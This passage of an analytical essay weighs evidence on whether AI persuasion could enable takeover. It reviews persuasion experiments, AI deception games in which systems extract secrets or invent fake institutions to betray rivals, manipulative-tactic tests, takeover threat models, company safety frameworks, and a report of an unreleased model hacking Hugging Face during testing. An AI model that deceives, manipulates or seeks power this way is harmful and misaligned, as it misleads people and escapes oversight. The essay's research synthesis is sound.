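The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each layperson and debater separately. None reliably beat the AI, and the best was still four points behind. The AI led on all ten issues and in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants. Its lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew a lot about the issue.

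By the definition given earlier, this is superhuman persuasion at one task and by one measure. Of the participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. About half of the initial opponents who talked with an AI were therefore not won over, even though changing sides had no consequences for them.

### Why the AI won

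The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. In the first experiment, a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both ends. First they brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 points after it.

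The researchers then limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI had to slow down, they rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, but their sense that it understood them fell only about half as much.

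The evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker than the evidence for speed and length. The researchers changed how fast and how much the AI wrote, so they can be confident that the two together made the difference. They didn't set the number of claims separately, so its apparent effect may partly come from something else in longer messages. They also can't tell why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point a particular person cares about. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, which a persuader with a weak case could exploit.

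The results on accuracy make this last possibility more worrying. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned as much from them. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner of lying or making things up when more of its claims were false. So an AI that wanted to mislead people in a chat like this would not need to be especially cunning, because most of them would not notice that its claims were false.

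Even so, takeover stories usually describe a different skill from the one seen in these experiments. In Bostrom's story, the AI understands people well enough to manipulate them. The AI in the experiments produced many relevant facts very quickly, and when it had to write as slowly as a person, it did about as well as a very good debater. Its lead should therefore carry over best to tasks where more information helps. An undecided voter may find 37 facts about housing policy useful, but extra facts are less useful to a union leader who knows exactly what pay rise her members will accept. The lead may also shrink in speech, because nobody can follow 294 spoken words a second.

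Defenders of the takeover argument can fairly answer that nobody outside a laboratory will make the AI wait 92 seconds, and that even when slowed down, the AI did as well as trained champions.

### How this fits with earlier studies

The result for speed and length builds on a larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues to find out what makes an AI more persuasive. Post-training, which means further training after a model has learned from a large body of text, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27%. These are relative increases, so a model that had moved people by 10 points would move them by about 15 after the most effective post-training.

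Making the models larger mattered less, as did tailoring the arguments to the individual. The successful methods worked by getting the models to use more information. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that these methods also made the models less accurate.

The 2026 experiments on opinions used the instructions that had worked best in this earlier research, which told the AI to persuade by providing information. This was a sensible way to test the AI at its best, but the two studies are not fully independent evidence about how AI persuades, since many of the same researchers ran both and had told the AI to rely on facts. The 2026 contest also provides little evidence about how well the same models would persuade through flattery, threats or patiently building trust.

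The finding on personalisation is reassuring if it holds up, because many people fear an AI that knows everyone's weak points. Earlier evidence was less reassuring. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 debated about as well as a human opponent, but did significantly better when given a little personal information about the other person. The *Science* study is far larger and deserves more weight, although an AI with access to years of someone's private messages might benefit more from personalisation.

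*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) summarises election experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. In the United States, Canada and Poland, AI systems shifted voters' preferences in conversation by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The approach therefore works in several countries and on candidates as well as policies, though these are still political opinions that people express in a chat.

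One review seems to contradict all this. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. The AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread out), which is too small to tell apart from zero.

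The review found a tie partly because it covers older models. It includes research up to May 2025, and five of its twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are much weaker than the models in the 2026 contest. The format probably mattered too, because in seven of the comparisons participants read a single message of no more than 500 words and could not reply. A short fixed message removes most of the AI's advantage in volume, so the results for the slowed-down AI would lead us to expect roughly a tie.

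However, the review only weakly supports the point about format. When Hölbling and colleagues compared conversations with single messages directly, they found no significant difference. A difference appeared only after they also adjusted for the model and the subject, and they warn that twelve results are too few for such a complicated analysis. They are more confident that the studies differ, and estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. A single figure for how persuasive AI is compared with humans therefore means little, because the answer depends on the system, the format and the task.

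### One model, three subjects

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most direct test of whether success at persuasion carries over between topics, using nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on public policy, finance and health. In the policy experiments it argued for or against a proposal. In finance it recommended one of two invented investment funds, and in health one of two invented food supplements.

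In every subject, about a third of the participants talked to an AI that had a hidden goal but had instructions not to deceive them. Another third talked to one that had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false promises. The rest read a set of cards that favoured one side. The researchers then recorded whether participants who had started on the opposite side changed their minds, and whether participants would put some of their bonus payment behind their choice. The participants' counts give these shares:

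| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides on investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides on supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave money to a policy campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Spent their bonus on a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The policy figures are close to those from the contest with human experts, in which 48% of opponents changed sides after talking with an AI. The cards, at 31%, did about as well as the human persuaders in that contest. The two studies used different people and different policies, so the similarity may be partly chance, but it suggests that the basic effect on political opinions is reliable.

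The results were different outside politics. The AI did much better than the cards on investments, but on supplements, the AI without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards at getting people to change sides, and it did worse at strengthening the views of people who already agreed with it. The AI clearly increased investment, but the small differences in campaign donations and supplement purchases could be chance. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that "none of these domains is highly predictive of the others", and recommend testing a model in each setting where its influence could do harm.

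That is good advice for anyone who tests models, but the experiments don't show that persuasive skill fails to carry over. To find out whether two skills go together, we need to compare many systems and see whether those better at one are also better at the other. Testing one model can show only that its results differ from subject to subject. In the same way, we can't learn whether good jumpers tend to be good throwers from one athlete who does better at the long jump than the javelin.

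The ranking of the subjects also depends on the cards. Among people who started in the middle or already leaned toward the view the cards supported, only 17% came to hold it much more strongly in finance. In health the figure was 58%, perhaps because the cards looked like reviews from real users. With the AI that was instructed to manipulate, the figures were 49% for finance and 59% for health. The AI's large lead in finance is therefore due as much to the weak finance cards as to the AI, which by this measure strengthened the views of a larger share of people in health.

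Gemini's weak result in health may also be due to its safety guardrails, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may have made it stiff and repetitive on health topics. Participants did find it less knowledgeable and less helpful on those topics. A model without the guardrails might have done better, in which case the weak result reflects the developer's restrictions rather than a lack of skill.

Every outcome in every subject also differed between at least two of the three countries, mostly between India and the other two. Participants in India were more likely to commit to action on policy and health, even though the AI strengthened their beliefs less. Results from British or American volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to how well the same AI would persuade people elsewhere.

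The AI instructed to manipulate used a manipulative tactic in 30% of its policy messages, compared with 9% for the AI without those instructions, but it was not detectably better at changing opinions on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt tended to go with smaller changes of mind, while disparaging another group of people and casting doubt on other sources of information tended to go with larger ones. These are only correlations, and the AI may have turned to some tactics because a conversation was already going badly. Still, they suggest that manipulation is not one general skill, and that using more of it does not always make an AI more persuasive.

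### Games of deception

A takeover by persuasion would probably require a lot of deception, which is a different task from honest argument. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Gausen (2025) separates three abilities: deception (deliberately misinforming someone), persuasion (directly convincing them), and relationship-seeking (encouraging them to treat the AI as a social partner). Gausen expects these abilities to work together in practice. For example, an AI might lie to win someone's trust and then use that trust to persuade them.

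AISI tested AI deception in conversational games with 16,000 people. The AI tried to get secret information out of participants, who had an incentive to withhold it if their partner was an AI. Gausen describes the AI systems as superhuman at this, though the talk gives no figure for how far they outperformed humans.

These games come closer to the second premise than the opinion experiments do, because the participants had a reason to refuse. But the AI could win by passing as human, and someone who gives a secret to an AI they mistake for a person has not necessarily given in to an AI they were trying to resist. Posing as a person would help an AI with fraud or espionage, but much less with officials who know they are dealing with an AI and have instructions not to do what it asks.

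Another game produced the opposite result. In *So Long Sucker*, which four game theorists including John Nash designed in 1950, players have to betray one another to win. A small independent project, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, first had AI systems play only each other. Google's Gemini invented fake institutions to fool its opponents and won 70% of the more complex games. Then 605 people played against the AI systems and won 88.4% of the time.

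This is weaker evidence than AISI's experiments. The players may have been unusually keen on such games, and an AI that lies convincingly can still lose because it plans its moves badly. But the project is a good reason to distrust tests in which AI systems fool only each other. It also shows that knowing a game involves deception isn't enough to predict the result. Extracting a secret in a chat and surviving a series of betrayals both require lying, but the second also requires keeping track of several rivals who are watching the player.

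### Do these skills go together?

Defenders of the takeover argument can again reply that skill at one task is evidence of skill at others. Debating, selling, lying and bargaining all draw on reasoning, knowledge and the ability to follow a conversation, so a model that is stronger in those areas should be better at all four tasks.

There is some evidence that AI systems persuade well and that the skill carries over between tasks. Gausen reports that larger models are more persuasive and that the most advanced ones move opinions by 12 to 16 points. *Lies We Can See* (2026), a paper on deception by AI agents, cites a 2023 study of a game called *Hoodwinked*, in which stronger models deceived better mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion. In the 2026 contest, AI beat the canvassers at both changing opinions and raising small charitable donations, and participants rated it as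 more empathetic.

General ability may make a model more persuasive, but a high persuasion score doesn't show that a model has much general ability. AISI's researchers found that special post-training could make small, openly available models as persuasive as the most advanced ones. Nothing suggests that this training also made the small models as good at planning, programming or science.

Even within persuasion, different tasks can require different methods. For the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to explain what each gift would achieve rather than simply provide as much information as possible. Earlier research had found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to take political action. The AI adapted well to these instructions, but an AI working by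 itself would have to discover the right approach for each new task, perhaps without anyone measuring its results.

A strong correlation would also not be enough evidence for the argument's defenders, because it would only rank the AI systems against each other. Even if the systems best at changing opinions were always the best at negotiating, they might still negotiate much worse than a good human negotiator.

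Linch, who considers a much wider range of influence than the experiments measure, guesses that AI in September 2026 was between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. Linch bases this more on the apparent lack of large effects in the world than on the experiments, and warns that experiments may understate what the models can do because ethical rules and practical limits stop researchers from getting the most out of them.

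On current evidence, persuasive skill probably carries over to similar tasks. An AI that can change minds about rent control in a text chat can very likely do the same for immigration, and perhaps for pensions advice. There is much less reason to assume that it could talk a general into a coup. No one has yet run the study that would settle the question, which would test many AI systems on the same set of very different tasks, with real people to persuade and skilled humans for comparison.

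### Influence that the experiments leave out

Negotiation is one of the largest gaps in the evidence. In the opinion experiments, only one side was trying to get anything. A negotiator faces someone who has their own aims, may be bluffing and can walk away. The negotiator also often has to make promises that the other side will believe. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better against AI than the people they tested. They also tested only text, and humans may be more or less persuasive when they speak or meet in person. Any advantage from speaking or meeting in person could be small, since other researchers have found that political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing.

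Leadership is even further from what these experiments tested. A leader has to hold a group together for months, settle its quarrels and keep its members' loyalty when things go wrong. Akbulut and colleagues point out that their experiments involve one person and one AI, so they only partly address the manipulation of groups. The same is true of the debating contest. An AI that won over a hundred people in separate chats would still have to get them to trust each other and work together.

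Ethics also limits what researchers can test. They can ask participants to risk a pound on an invented fund, but they can't try to talk them into betraying an employer or emptying their savings. We therefore know least about the requests most relevant to a takeover, and the lack of evidence that AI can get people to agree to them is only weak evidence that it can't.

Nearly all the persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, so the results are weak evidence about how persuasive an AI would be to people who have relied on it for years. Long relationships with other humans might also protect people from a persuasive AI, because a trusted friend could talk them out of believing what the AI told them.

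Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) have begun to study how relationships between people and AI develop. As Gausen describes their main experiment, 3,500 people talked over a month with AI systems that the researchers had adjusted to seek a closer or more distant relationship. People came to want the AI's company more even as they enjoyed it less, and they became most attached to systems that sought a relationship only moderately. These results concern attachment and wellbeing, and don't show whether someone who had grown attached to an AI would do something for it that they would refuse to do for a stranger.

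## How persuasive could any speaker become?

The second premise of the takeover argument requires an AI that can win over people who have good reason to refuse. If today's systems can't do this, defenders of the argument can reply that future systems will be better. How much better they can get depends on the skill's ceiling, the level that nobody can pass however clever they are. The ceiling in noughts and crosses is so low that a bright child can reach it, and a superintelligence could only draw with that child. Chess has a much higher ceiling, which is why computers easily beat the world champion. If persuasion is more like noughts and crosses, an AI could become the best persuader in history and still fall far short of what a takeover needs.

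### Scales of extreme persuasion

Linch sorts persuaders into four tiers. The median human is at the bottom, followed by the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson selling or a diplomat negotiating. The third tier is the human peak, such as Zhou Enlai at diplomacy or Bill Clinton at talking politics in person. An AI reaches the top tier, superhuman persuasion, if it is meaningfully better than people like these in several important respects. It doesn't need hypnosis or secret phrases that hijack the brain.

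A five-level scale of persuasion from an AI safety forum starts with subhuman and ordinary human ability. The third level is the charismatic leader, who can get some people to devote their lives to a cause. The fourth level has two versions. In the first, the AI acts as a charismatic leader to huge numbers of people at once, with a different approach for each. In the second, it gets individuals to do things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible. At the fifth level, it can make people do anything their bodies are capable of. The scale's author would be surprised if anything beyond the first version of level four were possible.

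OpenAI once had a scale for how persuasive its models were. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first set of rules for catastrophic risks, listed persuasion as one of four risks that OpenAI promised to track. A "Low" model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a "Medium" one matched a typical op-ed or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A "High" model would match a "country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect elections. A "Critical" one could get almost anyone to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest", which OpenAI called a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. The company would release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that still scored Critical.

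The three scales match only roughly:

| Forum scale | Linch's tiers | OpenAI's 2023 levels | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | Median human | Medium | Ahead in short text chats |
| No separate level | Median professional | Above Medium | Ahead of canvassers in text chats; few other jobs tested |
| Charismatic leader | Human peak | High | Ahead of champion debaters in text chats; leadership untested |
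| Mass-produced charismatic leader | Superhuman | Above High | None |
| Hypnotic | More than "superhuman" requires | Critical | None |
| Total control of behaviour | More than "superhuman" requires | Beyond Critical | None |

The simple takeover argument requires something like the Critical level, because it assumes that an AI could persuade whoever controls something to hand it over. Karnofsky's version requires only the level in the table's first row, along with hundreds of millions of copies and other ways of getting power. Bostrom's threshold doesn't fit in the table. An AI could have more influence than all governments, parties and advertisers combined and still fail to persuade most people to act against their interests, since governments and advertisers often fail at that too. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a small advantage over humans would be enough.

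The experiments reach the third row for only one narrow task. Based on laboratory results, Linch places mid-2026 systems between the professional level and the human peak, and thinks most researchers in the field would already call them weakly superhuman. But a debater is at the human peak in debating, while Zhou Enlai had many other skills that nobody has tried to measure in an AI.

### What the companies' rules cover now

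OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk has to meet five criteria before the company will track it:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools available in 2021.
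- People would feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria" but didn't go through the criteria one by one. It argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

This makes some sense for election propaganda, which does its damage slowly and which voters can partly undo, but much less for takeover, which by definition nobody can undo. OpenAI's decision isn't evidence of a low limit on persuasion, since the company never argued that an AI couldn't reach the Critical level. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion one of its "research categories", which cover risks it studies but doesn't yet track.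 The research category for long-range autonomy does include one part of persuasion, because it covers a model that can carry out something like a cyberattack by itself, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed".

Persuasion has since returned in a weaker form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, lists "harmful manipulation" among four systemic risks. OpenAI sets three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and calls its approach exploratory. It prefers to monitor for influence operations after release rather than test models beforehand. Monitoring could catch a customer running a propaganda campaign, but it would help less against a model that manipulated OpenAI's own staff before release.

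In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and no replacement seems to have appeared yet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite was prompted by hacking rather than persuasion. An unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, was close to the critical level for cyberattacks.

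Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably lead to more severe harm than people would suffer without generative AI. This wording is from version 3.1, published in April, the newest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends protecting such a model from theft as strongly as one that helps with weapons or cyberattacks, but less strongly than one that automates AI research, because manipulation does its harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

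Google defines its threshold by harm rather than skill, so it can't go in the table. A mediocre persuader could cross it in a setting where small changes in behaviour are very dangerous, and a brilliant one would not cross it if used only for harmless purposes. The threshold also covers only misuse by people. For AIs that might escape human control, Google watches for stealth, awareness of their situation and skill at AI research. So neither company has a threshold for an AI that persuades people for its own ends, which is the case that matters most to the takeover argument.

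### The case for a low ceiling

Very high skill ceilings seem to be rare outside formal fields such as chess and mathematics, which have clear rules, exact measures of success and little luck. Persuasion lacks all three. A speech that wins one election might lose the next, and nobody can be sure afterwards that the speech made the difference. Sceptics add that famous politicians usually rise to power only once or twice, and in one country. If political genius were a general skill, we might expect it to work in more than one setting, so perhaps these politicians succeeded because they happened to suit their circumstances.

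This evidence is weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone gets the chance to seek power in a second country. Winning power takes most of a lifetime, and few countries would let a retired foreign president stand for office. Lyndon Johnson is also a good counterexample, since he came to dominate student politics at his college, then a club for congressional assistants, and then the United States Senate. But all three were American institutions full of ambitious young or middle-aged men, so his career doesn't show that he would have done well in Chinese politics.

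Sceptics also argue that once a salesperson is reasonably competent, success depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. It is close to impossible to sell a car to someone who doesn't want one. Hypnosis also works best on people who want the hypnotist to succeed. If this is right, extra skill does little to overcome a determined refusal. But this is only partly reassuring, because an AI can make far more attempts than any salesperson.

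People may resist hostile persuasion because they evolved to. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that humans are much less gullible than most of us believe. Speakers often gain by misleading their listeners, so our ancestors would have done better by checking whether a speaker was competent and well-meaning than by believing everything they heard. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna uses this argument to explain why propaganda and marketing usually have small effects, if any, on people's attitudes. McKenna accepts that people can be tricked, but suggests there may be limits to how persuadable they are and doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than humans.

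On that last point the evidence now counts against McKenna, at least for short chats about politics. People in those chats also showed little vigilance, since they hardly noticed when the AI's claims were false. Mercier could reply that they had nothing to lose by being wrong about, say, rent control in an online study, and that people ought to be more vigilant when a mistake could do them more harm, such as losing their savings. But the cues people rely on may also fail them with an AI. Humans learned to be wary of other humans, who get nervous, contradict themselves and have obvious motives. A machine can lie without getting nervous, and most people have little idea whose interests it serves.

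*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that evolution made humans good at persuading. If so, machines should overtake us much sooner in mathematics, which evolution hardly shaped, than in persuasion. The essay then questions this argument, because language models can already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court. The argument is also more about when machines might overtake us than about how persuasive they could become, since evolution shaped running for even longer and people still built cars that are faster than any runner.

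### Hitler's speeches

Adolf Hitler is the best-known example of a speaker credited with almost magical power. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (2018), the political scientists Peter Selb and Simon Munzert tested whether he deserves that reputation, using data on his public speeches from 1927 to 1933 and the results of five national elections before the dictatorship.

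They could not simply compare the Nazi vote in towns that Hitler visited with the vote elsewhere, because the party chose carefully where to send him. Instead they used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes:

effect of a speech = (change in Nazi vote where he spoke) − (change in Nazi vote in similar places where he didn't)

Suppose the Nazi vote share rose from 18% to 37% in the places Hitler visited. If it also rose by 19 points in similar places he never visited, the estimated effect of his speeches is zero. Selb and Munzert found that the speeches had a negligible effect in four of the five elections. The exception was the presidential run-off of April 1932, which Hitler still lost, after an unusually short, intense and one-sided campaign.

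This is strong evidence against the idea that a spellbinding speaker can win over a hall full of opponents. It is weaker evidence about Hitler's overall influence, because the study measures what a local speech added, not what his leadership did for the party. People in towns he never visited could read about him in the newspaper or hear his ideas from local Nazis, and the comparison would miss any votes his speeches won there. Also, everyone at a rally hears the same speech, whereas an AI can answer each listener's objections. The exception is a little worrying, because an AI that controlled what people read could make every campaign one-sided.

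### The case for a high ceiling

People who think the limit on persuasiveness is high often start from the best human persuaders. Cult leaders, salespeople and politicians can each get remarkable results with some people. Perhaps most people are susceptible to at least one such persuader, even if no single persuader works on most people. If so, an AI that combined all their talents and used the right one for each listener could persuade nearly everyone.

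A little arithmetic shows what this argument depends on. Suppose that ten gifted persuaders can each win over one person in ten. If the people susceptible to one are no more likely than anyone else to be susceptible to another, the share that an AI with all ten talents could win over is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or nearly two-thirds. With twenty such talents it would be 88%. But if the same suggestible tenth of the population falls for every cult leader and every salesman, the combined AI still wins over only 10%. The real figure probably lies somewhere between these extremes. The argument also assumes that the AI can tell which approach will work before it has used up the listener's patience, since someone who has just turned down nine pitches is unlikely to welcome a tenth.

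Knowing a lot about the listener would therefore help. Most people have left years of messages, purchases and opinions online, and an AI that had read all of someone's might understand them better than their friends do. One optimistic guess is that such an AI could persuade you at least as well as you can persuade yourself. That might not be very well, since people often fail to talk themselves into things, such as going for a run before work. Sceptics also doubt that people differ enough for such detailed knowledge to matter. Campaigns already divide voters into groups, and going from a hundred types of voter to millions of individuals may add little.

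An AI could also exploit inconsistencies in people's preferences. Economists illustrate this with the "money pump", in which someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. A trader who starts them off with juice can charge a penny each time to swap it for coffee, then tea, then juice again, leaving them with the same drink and three pence less. An AI that found similar loops in someone's wishes about money, family or status could lead them far from where they started by steps that each felt like an improvement. In practice most people would notice the trick after a round or two, but a slow series of small concessions, each for a different reason, would be harder to spot.

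I think the strongest answer to the sceptics is that a machine could learn from differences too small for a person to detect. Suppose a persuader wants to know whether one opening line works better than another, and the true success rates are 50% and 51%. By a standard calculation, they would need about 39,000 conversations with each line to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The professional canvassers in the 2026 contest had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, so they could not have learned this from experience. A chatbot with millions of users could learn it in a day. Noise may therefore have kept human persuaders well below the limit of how persuasive a speaker could become.

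This works only where persuaders can try many times and see the results, as they can when seeking donations, making sales or shifting opinions on a 100-point scale. There are too few defence ministers to practise on in this way.

The honest persuader that Binder describes sets a minimum for how persuasive an AI could be, and Binder expects that minimum to be well above the human level for a sufficiently intelligent AI. But the minimum rises only as the AI finds more deals that suit both sides, so it doesn't tell us how far the same AI could push someone who stood to lose.

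### What model size and training have added

If persuasion had a low ceiling, we would expect AI systems to level off at about the skill of the best human persuaders, but if the ceiling were high, larger and better-trained models should keep improving past that level.

On the whole, AIs are now more persuasive than people. Tadepalli writes that they matched ordinary persuaders a couple of years ago and now beat the best available humans. In the 2026 contest, they moved people about 55% further than the elite debaters. There also seems to be room for more persuasion. If the control group had averaged 50 on the 100-point scale, a perfect persuader could have moved people by 50 points on average, while the AI moved them by about 13.

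Hackenburg and colleagues found that coached debaters tied with an AI that had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. We would expect roughly this result if skill, as distinct from speed and volume, levelled off near the best humans. It could also be a coincidence, because a single experiment can't distinguish a ceiling from skill that is still rising and happens to be passing the human level. Repeating the experiment with much stronger models, held to the same limits, would help to distinguish the two. If those models won easily, the case for a low ceiling would be much weaker.

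The evidence that larger models are more persuasive is mixed. McKenna cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which larger models were more persuasive, and the best of them matched humans in some settings. But in the much bigger *Science* study, size mattered less than extra training, and such training has even let small models catch up with the most advanced ones. This counts against the idea that a more intelligent system is automatically far more persuasive. It doesn't show that persuasiveness has a low ceiling, because if extra training can make models 50% more persuasive, they hadn't reached their limit before it.

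The same study counts against the argument from combined talents, because tailoring arguments to the individual made them little more persuasive. Either the models failed to match their approach to the person, or people differ less in what persuades them than the argument assumes. More detailed personal data might solve the first problem but not the second.

We can learn little from these results about the higher levels in the table. Training a model on opinion chats makes it better at those chats, but no study has measured how a model's size or training affects its ability to get people to act against their interests.

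### One person or millions

The limit on persuading one person can be very different from the limit on persuading a whole country. With one person, it depends on how much the AI knows about them, how long they will listen and how much they stand to lose. A superhuman chess program will lose to a mediocre player if it starts with half its pieces, and a brilliant persuader who can only send text to a suspicious stranger is similarly handicapped. Total control of behaviour seems especially unlikely. Researchers can find odd-looking inputs that make an AI system misbehave, usually by studying its internal workings or testing it thousands of times. Nobody can do either to a human brain through a chat window, and a phrase that worked on one brain might not work on another.

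An AI that reaches millions of people may need only a small effect on each. If it made each of 40 million voters one percentage point more likely to support its candidate, the candidate would gain about 400,000 votes, enough to decide a close election, and almost none of those voters would have noticed anything unusual. McKenna therefore worries less about the quality of AI persuasion than about its quantity, and about the few powerful companies that could come to dominate the arguments people hear.

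Mass persuasion used to be limited because a politician on television has to say the same words to everyone. Politicians usually respond by saying whatever most people want to hear, or by being so vague that everyone hears agreement. An AI can hold a separate conversation with each voter, which seems to be much more persuasive than a broadcast. Tadepalli notes that when AIs talked with voters before recent national elections, the effects were several times larger than those of typical political ads. But an AI can't promise lower rents to tenants and higher rents to landlords for long, because tenants and landlords talk to each other and to journalists. People who adopt a belief also pass it on and press their neighbours to share it, which could take a movement further than the AI's own conversations would, though not always in the direction the AI wanted.

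If a takeover depends on one guard, the AI must be able to persuade that particular guard, and people vary enormously in how far they can be persuaded. Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian peasant with a reputation as a healer, gained great influence over the last Tsar of Russia and especially over the Tsarina, who believed that he could help their haemophiliac son. He would probably have had no such influence over a healthy family. He also failed to win over the people around the couple, and in December 1916 a group of noblemen and politicians murdered him.

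## Does a changed opinion become lasting or costly action?

The third premise is that people whose minds have changed take costly action and keep it up. But people often agree that they should see a dentist, give more to charity or leave a job they hate, and years later they still haven't. Psychologists have measured this gap between opinion and action, and researchers have recently begun to test whether AI can get people to act on their opinions.

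### From intention to behaviour

Psychologists usually place an intention between an opinion and an act. For example, you come to believe that running is good for you, decide to run on Tuesday, and then either go or don't. People who intend to do something do it far more often than people who don't. But this doesn't show how much strengthening someone's intention would change what they do, because people with strong intentions may already have the habit.

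In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experimental tests in which researchers strengthened the intentions of randomly chosen people and then looked at their behaviour. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour by only 0.36. This put the average treated person above about 75% of the control group in intention but only about 64% in behaviour, where 50% would mean the treatment had no effect.

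In a later review, *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb conclude that changing people's intentions does not guarantee a change in what they do. An opinion is a step further from action than an intention is. According to Sheeran, Maki and colleagues, in *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, theories of health behaviour agree that norms (what other people do and expect) and self-efficacy (confidence that you can do the thing) matter as well as attitudes. A civil servant might agree with everything an AI told her and still not leak a document, because her colleagues would despise her for it or because she didn't know how to get it out of the building.

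Efforts to change behaviour can still work quite well. *How Effective are Behavior Change Interventions* reports an average effect on behaviour of 0.50 across 123 programmes based on one well-known theory. That theory covers norms and people's sense of control as well as attitudes, which may be why the programmes did better than Webb and Sheeran's figure suggests. An AI that wanted people to act rather than agree could copy these programmes.

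### Signatures and donations

The largest test of whether AI can get people to act used real petitions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments. In each conversation, an AI tried to get the participant to sign one of eight petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and press a button. The researchers counted people as signing only if they completed every step.

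In September 2025, people who had talked with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group. In March 2026, with newer models and instructions designed to produce action, the difference was 19.7 points. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) gives signing rates of about 21% without persuasion and about 40% with it, but these fit only the March experiment. The often-repeated claim that AI doubled signing among all 14,779 people is therefore too strong, though even the smaller effect is large for a chat of about seven minutes.

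This seems to contradict the psychologists, because the AI affected action more than opinion. In March, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The explanation seems to be that the two effects occurred in different people. When Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants by their earlier views, they found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. The AI was getting sympathisers to do something they had already been willing to do. Political scientists call this mobilisation, and campaigns put a lot of effort into it because they need their supporters to vote.

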